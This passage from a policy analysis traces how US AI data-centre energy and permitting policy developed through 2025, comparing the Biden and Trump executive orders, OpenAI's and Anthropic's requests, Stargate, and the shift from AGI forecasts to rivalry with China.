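| June 30, 2025 | The two departments announce winners and set out the lease terms |
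| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all permits for construction, or do so as soon as the law allows |
| January 1, 2026 | Developers begin construction (a target for the leases) |
| December 31, 2027 | The sites run at full capacity (a target for the leases) |

Agencies would have had six months to finish the permits after choosing the winners, far less than a full NEPA statement usually takes. To help meet that deadline, Biden told the Defense Department to review the environmental effects of AI data centers in general while companies prepared their bids, so that the review of each site could build on that work. He also told agencies to look for categorical exclusions they could apply. Anthropic's July 2025 calendar followed much the same sequence, with permits half a year later.

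The order applies to a "frontier AI data center", which it defines as one that can be used to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its day, in either performance or the computation used to develop it. The definition specifies no number of gigawatts or level of intelligence. Because the standard rises as the best models improve, a site just big enough to train the best model of 2025 would probably be too small by the end of 2027. The phrase "gigawatt-scale" comes from the White House fact sheet issued with the order. The order itself mentions a gigawatt only as the spare capacity that Interior should look for in nearby power lines.

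Developers had to obtain enough new clean power for the whole site, deliverable to it and matched to its use hour by hour. Companies often match clean power to their use over a full year, which lets them count extra solar power at noon against gas power at midnight. With hourly matching, a one-gigawatt data center needs a gigawatt of clean power at midnight too. If solar panels average a quarter of their rated output, running the site on solar alone would take four gigawatts of panels, batteries to store much of the energy for the night, and more panels to cover the batteries' losses.

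The order counts wind, solar, hydroelectric, geothermal and nuclear power as clean energy, along with fossil-fuel plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, interviewed with Arnab Datta and Della Rocca for ChinaTalk's *Energy*, called the clean-energy requirement one of the order's two big gaps. He argued that gas plants with carbon capture could not be ready in time. Della Rocca saw little chance of new nuclear power before the 2030s, and the order sets the end of 2035 as the date for new reactors to serve data centers.

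All three guests were enthusiastic about new geothermal methods, which use drilling techniques from the shale industry to reach hot rock. But Datta estimated that three wells produce about ten megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site would need 300 wells. Datta believed that Fervo, a leading company in the field, was building a plant of about 400 megawatts. That left mainly solar, wind and batteries as options for the end of 2027. These can work but need a lot of land and equipment.

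Fist also objected that building on federal land triggers NEPA reviews. Fist and Datta wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to speed up those reviews and give data centers priority for transformers and turbines.

Biden's order required developers to pay for everything, including the agencies' environmental reviews, new transmission, rent at market rates and the eventual removal of the buildings. This was nearly the opposite of the backstops OpenAI had proposed two months earlier. On federal sites, the order would have kept the cost of a canceled data center off other customers' electricity bills, at least on paper. For private land, Biden ordered a study of electricity prices and technical help for state commissions. He also offered manufacturers one small backstop. He told the Energy Department to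 consider buying transformers in advance and reselling them, so that factories could expand without fear of losing their customers.

Developers had to meet federal standards for protecting their buildings, their computers and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to test models for national-security risks, and to offer the government access to the models for national-security work. Labor standards were weaker in the order than in the fact sheet publicizing it. The fact sheet lists prevailing wages among the developers' contractual obligations, but the order treats a plan to pay them as one of sixteen factors for choosing among bidders and does not include it in the lease terms.

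The two secretaries had to require even the listed terms only as far as they judged them consistent with the law and with national defense, national security or the public interest. The whole order depended on Congress for funding, and nobody outside the government could sue to enforce it.

### What Biden's officials expected

The order does not mention AGI. Biden cited national security, economic competitiveness and leadership in clean energy as his reasons, and he tied the schedule to staying ahead of competitors "racing to take the lead in AI development and adoption".

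Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on the order, told ChinaTalk that it was urgent because the computation for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even with more efficient chips, he said, a training run would need gigawatts within a few years. He said twice that this assumed current trends would continue. The growth rule gives a similar answer. If computation grows fivefold a year, and efficiency and run length increase as in EPRI's example, the largest run's power demand rises from 100–150 megawatts in 2025 to 0.8–1.2 gigawatts in 2027. With fourfold growth, it reaches a gigawatt about a year later. The order's target of December 2027 therefore fits the upper part of Della Rocca's range and does not depend on a date for AGI.

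Buchanan's account does involve AGI. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office and that the next team would have to address. Klein replied that he found such policy conversations frustrating because they begin with what may be the most transformative technology in human history arriving in two to three years, then turn to what to do about it. But Buchanan was speaking in hindsight about Biden's AI policy as a whole, in an interview about AGI, so his words are better evidence of what officials believed than of why they chose a particular deadline.

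Officials could hold both views. Someone who trusted only the trend in computation would have wanted gigawatt sites by about the same year as someone who expected AGI. The expectation of very powerful AI is easier to see in the security terms. A government has little reason to guard the weights of an ordinary commercial chatbot like a defense secret, or to ask for regular national security assessments of it. Biden's order refers to "powerful future systems" that adversaries might use against the American military, and the lease terms follow from that fear.

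In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the Klein interview and accuses both administrations of acting as "chief enabler" of a race to AGI through investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction. Order 14141 fits the charge about executive authority, which it used to speed up building. It is a poor example of inaction, since a company that built on private land would have escaped most of its conditions.

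### The energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, the day he took office. In Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), he called the country's capacity to produce, transport, refine and generate energy "far too inadequate". The declaration allows agencies to use emergency powers to advance energy projects. The summary in George Mason University's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency, Executive Order 14156* (2025) mentions a priority role for the Army Corps of Engineers and oversight of exemptions from the Endangered Species Act.

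The order covers oil, natural gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Trump renewed this one in January 2026 with *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (Federal Register, 2026).

Trump had campaigned on drilling for oil and gas, and at the White House the next day he still described the emergency with the slogan "drill, baby, drill". But Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025) reported that he also connected his energy orders to AI there.

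### The Stargate launch

On January 21, Trump introduced Altman, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The three were there to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Trump promised an investment of "$500 billion at least" and over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately" (Trump 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*).

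Son was more careful, saying that Stargate would start deploying $100 billion at once, "with a goal of making $500 billion" within four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) states that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion and that the partners were still finalizing "definitive agreements". Son also recalled that he had promised Trump $100 billion the month before and that Trump had told him to make it $200 billion. "Now I came back with $500", Son said, as if Stargate were the enlarged promise. A few minutes later, Trump counted Stargate as an addition to the earlier promise.

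AGI came up twice in the opening speeches. Son thought it was coming "very, very soon", with artificial superintelligence to follow. Altman called Stargate the most important project of the era. He spoke of AGI being built in the United States, along with a new industry and hundreds of thousands of jobs, and told Trump that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President". Neither man named a year. Ellison talked about electronic health records and cancer vaccines. Trump introduced the project by talking about jobs, competition with China and the size of the buildings, and he asked Altman how AI would help cure diseases.

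Trump offered to help with electricity. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations, because we have an emergency", he said. He wanted developers to be able to build power plants beside their data centers.

Part of Stargate was already under construction. Ellison said that the project would be impossible without Trump, then said that ten half-million-square-foot buildings were going up in Texas, with plans for 20. The site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, leased from the developer Crusoe, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project*. Two months earlier, while Biden was still president, Data Center Dynamics had reported that OpenAI would use a one-gigawatt site that Crusoe was building in Texas. The press had also used the name Stargate in March 2024, for a supercomputer that OpenAI was planning with Microsoft.

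The new elements were mostly financial. SoftBank took responsibility for the funding, and Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX joined as shareholders. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive role as OpenAI's cloud provider in return for the first chance to supply any new capacity. The $500 billion goal was also new. The announcement did not include a figure in gigawatts, but at the price in OpenAI's September paper, $100 billion for five gigawatts, $500 billion would buy 25 gigawatts, or five of the campuses that Dominguez had heard about.

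Elon Musk objected within hours. He was advising Trump on cutting government spending at the time, and his company xAI competes with OpenAI. On his social network, X, he wrote that Stargate's backers did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site. A visit would have shown that construction was under way, which Musk had not denied, but not whether the backers had the other $400 billion, or even most of the first $100 billion. OpenAI's written announcement included intentions and unfinished agreements, which is consistent with a project that still had to raise much of its money.

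### Two presidents in a hurry

Biden and Trump both wanted the largest AI data centers built in the United States within about four years, expected private companies to pay for them, and saw electricity as the main obstacle. They disagreed about which power plants to support. Biden's lease terms excluded ordinary gas plants, and Trump's emergency order left out solar and wind. Yet OpenAI had told the Commerce Department that two kinds of plant, gas and solar, could be built in under two years. Both presidents favored nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power, but none of these was likely to supply many new gigawatts by 2027.

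Neither policy forbade the other president's preferred energy source, so a developer on private land could burn gas under Biden and install solar panels under Trump. Gas was also slower in practice than OpenAI's construction time implies because manufacturers had sold out of turbines, according to Datta in the ChinaTalk interview.

The other conditions disappeared at the launch. Trump did not ask for labor standards, security rules for model weights or government testing in exchange for his help. A guest in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) traces this contrast to different ideas of what matters about AI. Biden's officials concentrated on very large models and the giant data centers that train them, while Trump's later plan stressed the adoption of AI throughout the economy. Officials who worry about a few extraordinary models have more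 reason to attach conditions to data centers than officials who care mainly about adoption. Stargate doesn't fit this contrast neatly, since the men who launched it were promising AGI.

The launch did not legally commit the government to anything. The money was private, and Trump's spoken promise of emergency declarations did not bind any agency. The previous day's emergency order had legal force, but it only gave agencies faster ways to approve energy projects and did not grant Stargate any permits. Biden's order was still the presidential order dealing specifically with sites for AI data centers. Its first deadline, for the Defense and Energy departments to identify sites on their land, was five weeks away, and Trump left the order in force until July.

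## March to July 2025: what the companies asked for and what the government adopted

In the spring of 2025, Biden's order still applied to AI sites on federal land, but the Trump administration was collecting advice for its own policy. Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan on January 23, and two weeks later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in it. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied by the March 15 deadline, along with think tanks, civil-society groups and business associations.

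### Anthropic's letter of March 6

Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, counted Anthropic among the first technology companies to publish a response, and summed up its energy requests with a Trump slogan, "build, baby, build". Energy was one of six subjects in the response. Anthropic began with government testing of models, export controls on chips and security at AI laboratories, and turned to electricity on the sixth page, under the heading of prosperity.

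The letter is the clearest case of a company pairing a dated AGI forecast with a request for power. The forecast that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027 is on page two. The five-gigawatt training run is on page six and the 50-gigawatt target is on page seven, both dated 2027. Anthropic left the connection implicit and did not write that powerful AI would need a five-gigawatt site. Its stated reason for building was that the United States had to "maintain its competitive edge", which would still be a reason if powerful AI were decades away.

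Anthropic also gave two timetables in the letter. It wrote that the country would need "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, meaning by March 2028, and then proposed 50 gigawatts by 2027. The country added about 40 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to figures Anthropic published in July. At that pace, it would add about 110 gigawatts between the letter and the end of 2027, so meeting the target would have taken nearly half of all new capacity for one industry.

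The measures for reaching the target were milder than the target itself:

- Federal agencies should review permits faster, enforce timelines and coordinate with one another.
- They should speed up the approval of transmission lines that connect new power sources to new data centers.
- The federal government should work with states and local governments to lighten their permitting.
- It should consider spending existing federal money on energy infrastructure.
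- It should explore putting power plants and data centers side by side on federal property.

Almost any administration that wanted more data centers could have agreed to this list. Anthropic did not specify a type of power plant or a federal site, or discuss how developers and ratepayers should split the costs.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI did not mention AGI in its three infrastructure papers in 2024, but it did in the first paragraph of its March 13, 2025 response. Lehane (2025), who signed the response, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI)" while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. He gave no year for AGI and no estimate of the power needed, although OpenAI had told the Commerce Department four months earlier that advanced models might require 100 gigawatts.

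Lehane did make a general argument for larger data centers. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies those resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the computing, three steps take 1,000 times. On its own, this would be a reason to stop after a few steps, but Lehane wrote that the economic value of each step grows even faster than the resources it requires. He stated this as OpenAI's belief and gave no data to support it. His argument for continued building doesn't depend on AGI being near, but if he is wrong about economic value, each new generation of sites will be a worse investment than the last.

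Most of OpenAI's requests, including the transmission act and the AI Economic Zones, had already appeared in its November 2024 blueprint. In the earlier version of the zones, states and towns that approved projects quickly would get a share of the computing, according to Data Center Dynamics. Lehane now suggested that the zones could also include categorical exclusions from NEPA, such as a national security waiver.

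He also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. Under Title I of that law, the government can mark a purchase as a "rated order", which the manufacturer must fill ahead of ordinary ones. Data centers would get their equipment sooner, but a utility replacing a failed transformer might wait longer, because a rated order does not increase the number of transformers available.

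For financing, Lehane supported a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and federal guarantees and purchase commitments, all of which he described as solutions the administration had already proposed. In November, OpenAI had wanted the government to commit to buying electricity from expensive energy projects. Under the new proposal, the government would instead commit to buying computing, which would support the data center's income directly.

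Google asked federal and local governments to work together on reforms to meet "surging energy needs". According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Google's energy requests included faster federal permitting, more transmission, continued funding for the Energy Department's loan office, and support for advanced geothermal power and small nuclear reactors.

### The Energy Department tests the market

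In April, the Department of Energy asked companies whether they would build AI infrastructure on its land. It wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operations by the end of 2027. Biden's order had set nearly the same targets, so the new administration was still pursuing his land program a month after the companies had sent their letters.

OpenAI (2025) again proposed economic zones in its May 7 reply to the department. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, asked for an "all-of-government" approach to fast-track permits on the department's sites. Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) reports that OpenAI also responded to a House working group on AI and energy, which Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, had launched in February. In a June paper, OpenAI (2025) suggested that the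 zones could also support schools and community centers, which might make the zones easier for local residents to accept.

### *Build AI in America*

Anthropic's July report was much more specific than its letter. Anthropic argued that the executive branch could carry out the program without new powers from Congress. It moved the dates for both the 50 gigawatts and the five-gigawatt training run to 2028. The report gave no date for powerful AI or AGI, and all of its future dates concern electricity, permits and construction.

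Anthropic cited national security, economic strength and China as its reasons for hurrying. It said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, and typically issued construction permits within three to six months. The company's most detailed request for power did not include the forecast that had accompanied its first one. In a statement on July 23, Anthropic still wrote that powerful AI systems "are going to be developed in the coming years", but it no longer gave a year.

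Anthropic wanted the government to lease Defense and Energy department land in the West for the largest training sites, with power plants on nearby land managed by the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management. As on other federal land, a NEPA review would replace state and local land-use permits. The bureau had already studied the effects of solar plants on more than 30 million acres, and the review of a new plant could reuse that work.

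Anthropic also proposed a "programmatic" NEPA review, a general review of data centers, like the one Biden had ordered. The time this saves depends on how much of a data center's impact is the same at every site, since water supply, noise and the route of the power line differ from place to place. Anthropic's other proposals were categorical exclusions, national security exemptions in the agencies' own rules, and a narrow exemption from Congress for AI data centers on federal sites.

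Power lines were harder, because states normally approve them. Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 lets the Energy Department join a private company in building a line. States can regulate a federal agency's project only if Congress consents, and the department concluded that Congress did not consent in this law, so the department can approve the line without the states. Section 1222 applies only where two federal power agencies operate, but Anthropic pointed to a similar provision in the 2021 infrastructure law. It argued that federal approval would also let the government charge developers instead of ratepayers for a line.

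The most forceful proposal was Anthropic's suggestion that, if nothing else worked, the president could order utilities to connect power sources to the grid for leading AI training sites. The company identified two possible legal bases. One was the Defense Production Act, on the theory that an interconnection is a service the president can prioritize for national defense. The other was Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows the energy secretary to order temporary connections in an emergency caused by "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy".

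Both options have weaknesses. A utility could object that demand a company predicted three years ahead is not sudden. The secretary would also have to renew a Section 202(c) order every 90 days, which makes it a poor basis for financing a power plant. Anthropic acknowledged that the step could be operationally and politically difficult. It limited the Defense Production Act option to sites that could not get a connection any other way.

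Anthropic's second set of proposals was meant to help smaller inference sites around the country. The Army Corps of Engineers would issue a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers. The Energy Department would designate transmission corridors where it could speed up approvals, although Anthropic doubted that this would help by 2028. The government would build up reserves of transformers and turbines by guaranteeing to buy them when prices fell below a set level. Anthropic also wanted developers to be able to use any source of power, arguing that ruling some out would make American AI less competitive.

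### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23. E&E News counted 90 recommended actions in it (*White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*). Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, compared the contest to the space race, and promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once.

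They did not mention AGI, and some of what they wrote fits badly with the idea. They promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it", whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House said the main obstacle to AI's benefits was slow adoption by large organizations, not necessarily a lack of better models. An official who expected the next models to transform the world within two years would probably have emphasized other things.

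The plan's second part, on infrastructure, begins with the claim that American energy capacity has "stagnated since the 1970s" while China built out its grid (text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House recommended new categorical exclusions, use of federal land, and looser rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. It also wanted to explore a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers that would not require developers to notify the Army Corps before starting work.

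The White House wanted to keep existing power plants from closing too early, get more out of existing power lines, and find ways for large customers to use less power when supply is tight. It also wanted to give priority for new grid connections to "dispatchable" plants, whose output operators can raise when they need power. This favors gas and nuclear plants over wind and solar. The plan sets no capacity target in gigawatts and no deadline.

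Support for new transmission was limited. On the day the plan came out, the Energy Department canceled a loan guarantee for the Grain Belt Express, a planned long-distance power line running east from Kansas, according to S&P Global's *Trump's AI action plan targets power sector reforms* (2025).

### Executive Order 14318

Trump signed an order on permits the same day, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). Unlike the plan, which only makes recommendations, the order directs agencies to act, within existing law and the money Congress provides. As with Biden's order, nobody outside the government can sue to enforce it.

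The order covers two kinds of project. A data center project needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or the production of synthetic data. A component project supplies what such data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, transformers, chips and power plants. Either kind becomes a "Qualifying Project" by passing any one of four tests:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
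- The project adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- The project protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

A data center project needs more than 100 megawatts by definition, so every one passes the second test. The other three tests matter mainly for power plants, lines and factories.

The order's threshold of 100 megawatts was at the low end of what the largest training runs drew in 2025, and a fiftieth of the power planned for Anthropic's five-gigawatt site. Biden had limited his leases to sites that could develop the best models of their day, but Trump's definition also covers data centers used only to answer chatbot questions. That broader definition fits a policy of building AI infrastructure in general, without favoring the few sites where a company might train AGI.

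In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and "offtake agreements", meaning commitments to buy what a project produces. The order provides no new money. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives loans, grants and tax incentives as examples but omits the purchase commitments.

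*Environmental reviews.* Agencies had ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and the Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones. Trump also told agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control over the project, and so does not require a NEPA review. A developer could then borrow $4 billion from the government for a $10 billion campus without a NEPA review of the loan. NEPA could still apply for another reason, such as a lease of federal land.

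*Timetables and other permits.* The Permitting Council may publish schedules for qualifying projects and move eligible ones into FAST-41, a program created by a 2015 law to coordinate federal reviews. To help these projects, the Environmental Protection Agency must change its rules on air, water, toxic substances and polluted sites, and find polluted land that developers could reuse. Wildlife agencies are to hold one consultation covering common construction work over the next ten years, instead of a new one for each project. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide wetlands permit. Developers on private land must still follow state and local environmental laws (DLA Piper, 2025).

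Trump's order says the Interior and Energy departments must offer suitable federal sites after consulting industry. The Defense Department is to lease land competitively when its secretary considers this necessary or desirable. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's sets no minimum number of sites and no date by which a data center should open.

A single sentence revoked Biden's Order 14141, including its lease conditions on clean power, costs, security and model testing. Agencies could still write similar terms into a lease, but no presidential order now required them to. The revocation also ended Biden's instruction for a general environmental review of data centers, in the same month that Anthropic requested one.

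### Requests and results

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's March submissions and Anthropic's July report with the plan and the order. "Not adopted" means that neither the plan nor the order includes the request. Officials may have rejected it, postponed it or never considered it.

| Request | Who asked | Plan or order of July 23 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Anthropic, March | No target in gigawatts | Not adopted |
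| Faster federal reviews with timelines | Anthropic, March | Published schedules, use of FAST-41 | Adopted |
| Categorical exclusions from NEPA | OpenAI, March; Anthropic, July | Search for existing exclusions, creation of new ones | Adopted |
| Programmatic NEPA review of data centers | Anthropic, July | Single consultation on endangered species only | Adopted in part |
| Federal land for data centers and power | Anthropic, March and July | Sites from three departments, no opening dates | Adopted |
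| Help with state and local permits | Anthropic, March; OpenAI, March | Help for states in reusing polluted land | Adopted in part |
| Federal approval of power lines in place of states | Anthropic, July | Nothing comparable | Not adopted |
| National Transmission Highway Act | OpenAI, March | Better use of existing lines | Not adopted |
| Compulsory grid connections as a last resort | Anthropic, July | Priority for dispatchable plants, no compulsion | Not adopted |
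| First claim on turbines and transformers | OpenAI, March | Nothing comparable | Not adopted |
| Loans, guarantees and purchase commitments | OpenAI, March; Anthropic, July (mostly loans and guarantees) | Commerce Department initiative, no new money | Adopted in part |
| Nationwide wetlands permit | Anthropic, July | Army review of the need for one | Adopted in part |
| Free choice of power source | Anthropic, July | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal named, solar and wind not | Adopted in part |
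| Security standards for AI computing sites | Anthropic, March | Standards for high-security military and intelligence sites | Adopted in part |
| NEPA relief for projects with minority federal funding | Neither | Included in the order | Added |
| Reuse of polluted land | Neither | Included in the order | Added |
| Protection of existing power plants from early closure | Neither | Included in the plan | Added |
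| End of Biden's conditions for federal sites | Neither | Order 14141 revoked | Added |

The entry on power sources depends on how one reads the order. The order's choice of examples, with coal among them, indicates which sources the administration preferred. But its list of components begins with "including", so a lawyer could argue that it also covers solar panels.

### How much came from the companies

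In its July 23 statement, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March letter. The word could mean that the letter influenced the plan or only that the two were similar. A law firm's summary on Mondaq went further, describing the initiative as "driven by tech leaders" who had advocated faster permits.

Most of the requests the government adopted had earlier supporters. In September 2024, the Biden administration had promised permitting timetables and help with wetlands permits at the meeting with AI companies and the heads of AES and Exelon. In January 2025, Biden had ordered the use of federal land and a search for categorical exclusions. Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress had proposed using the Defense Production Act to speed up reviews and get equipment for data centers before OpenAI asked for rated orders.

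Even without hearing from Anthropic, the administration would have had plenty of reasons by July to loosen environmental rules for large projects. As part of his own energy agenda, Trump had declared the energy emergency and ordered agencies to simplify NEPA reviews, a step that Anthropic praised in its July report. In February he set up a National Energy Dominance Council to advise on infrastructure and regulatory barriers. In May the Supreme Court, in a case about a railway in Utah, gave agencies more freedom to limit the scope of their reviews.

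Requests made by only one company are a better test of company influence, because a match between such a request and the policy would be hard to explain otherwise. These requests had little success. The July documents do not include the 50-gigawatt target, the federal partnerships for power lines, the compulsory connections or OpenAI's economic zones. Officials seem to have adopted the requests that already suited them.

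Two of the partial matches are less distinctive than they first appear. The order includes purchase commitments, which OpenAI had been promoting since November 2024, but Lehane himself credited the administration with the idea. Anthropic proposed the wetlands permit in its July report, which came out at most three weeks before the plan. The White House also specified that developers should not have to notify the Army Corps first, which Anthropic had not proposed. Officials may have seen a draft of the report or heard the idea from Anthropic in a meeting, but they are at least as likely to have got it from someone else.

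The companies probably did more to focus policy on data centers than to shape the specific measures. Trump's emergency order of January 20 covered energy supply in general. Six months later, he issued a permitting order specifically for data centers, under which large AI sites qualified automatically. The companies had spent two years telling officials that AI would need gigawatts of power, which plausibly explains part of this change. Biden's order, which the companies had also lobbied for, may be another part of the explanation, since it had already singled out AI data centers.

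Neither the plan nor the order gives AGI as a reason for its policies. The closest the White House came was a warning that the most powerful AI systems may pose new security risks "in the near future", which it used to justify testing models, not building power plants. Officials could have believed an AGI forecast without saying so publicly, particularly since it would alarm workers they were promising not to replace. The texts show only that the administration could defend its policy without such a forecast. Finding out whether one persuaded anyone in private would require drafts, messages and testimony.

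### A European comparison

In Europe, a request for documents linked an official AI forecast to statements by AI executives. On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a European Union budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that now "we expect this to happen already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what this was based on. The sources it eventually received included statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The National (2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* also names Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

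More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that the number of signatures later passed 200, and argues that the Commission relies on the views of American technology executives when it makes AI policy. The executives' forecast may be true, but they have a commercial interest in it, so a government that adopts it should have some independent reason to believe it. Von der Leyen's wording had become firmer since the Paris AI summit in February, where she said only that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

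The connection to public spending is weaker. On February 11, the EU announced €20 billion for four "AI gigafactories", large computing sites for developing the most complex models (Fortune, 2025). Von der Leyen's budget speech came three months later, in May, so her remark there cannot have prompted the funding. The more cautious version of the forecast dates from the same summit as the gigafactories, but the Commission said the sites were for open, collaborative development of AI. In May, von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a budget that could respond quickly to events, and she did not tie it to any particular computing site.

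## August to December 2025: the case for power shifts from AGI dates to rivalry with China

Two weeks after the White House published its plan, OpenAI released GPT-5. Many people had expected a breakthrough, but the model was a modest improvement and its launch was botched. Technology executives became less eager to talk about AGI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman was confident in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by summer was calling it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

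In autumn 2025, OpenAI asked for much more electricity than before, citing China's pace of construction. Over the same months, the officials in charge of AI policy said publicly that AGI was not close. The period is therefore a rough test of whether the forecasts had influenced officials. If they had backed the build-out because they expected AGI soon, their support should have weakened once they no longer expected it.

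### White House doubts about AGI

Sacks, the president's AI adviser, posted a statement on X within days of the GPT-5 launch. He argued that "doomers" had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave its competitors behind. Instead, he said, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability, and the models still needed people to instruct them and check their work. He wrote that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). His argument is stronger against one company getting far ahead than against AGI, since five companies could all build AGI within a few months of one another.

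Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025) quotes and disputes the remark in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within a year at most. But he argued that GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend, so it could not rule out AGI within a few years, which is the period that matters for policy. His logic is right, because one company's disappointing model in August 2025 is evidence against AGI by early 2026 but only weak evidence about 2028.

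Not everyone in the industry had backed away from near-term forecasts. At the end of August, Jack Clark of Anthropic said he still expected developers to be able to build powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027.

In September, Krishnan told an interviewer that the administration wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. In the race with China, "the metric is market share", he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by the amount of text that each country's models process, though nobody had good data on Chinese use. Competition for market share has no end date. It also requires a different mix of data centers, with more inference for customers and less emphasis on one enormous training run.

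### OpenAI's "electron gap"

OpenAI set out its new argument in September in a second infrastructure blueprint, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total American capacity (1,251 gigawatts). OpenAI called the difference between the two countries the "electron gap". It also noted that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none.

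On October 27, Lehane (2025) sent Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, an 11-page letter with a target. He wanted the country to build 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice the 51 gigawatts it had added in 2024. Anthropic's 50 gigawatts had been for AI alone, over about three years. Lehane's target covered the whole country, including ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants, and he did not say how much of it AI would need. To reach it, he asked for:

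- An extension of the tax credit for chip factories to transformers, specialized steel, AI servers and AI data centers.
- Grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and for industries where Chinese state support distorts the market, such as copper and rare earths.
- A strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, modeled on the national petroleum reserve.
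- Faster permits under the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and NEPA, with new categorical exclusions.
- More federal power to approve transmission lines that states are holding up.
- Quicker grid connections for large customers that can cut their use when power is short.

For the last of these, Lehane pointed to Texas, where projects can connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to use less power in the meantime. He also welcomed the Energy Department's request, made days earlier, that FERC take charge of connecting large loads.

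OpenAI had promised in September to use less power at peak times, and said it was already designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. The offer makes sense for a company that wants a grid connection soon, though it is odd for one in a desperate race to AGI.

AGI appears twice in the October letter, both times in OpenAI's statement of its mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. Lehane gave no date for AGI and did not use it to argue for the 100 gigawatts. In *Electrons Are Destiny*, OpenAI avoided the term even when stating its mission, which it gave as ensuring that "as AI advances, it benefits all of humanity". Lehane had opened his March submission to the same office by saying that American AI was approaching AGI.

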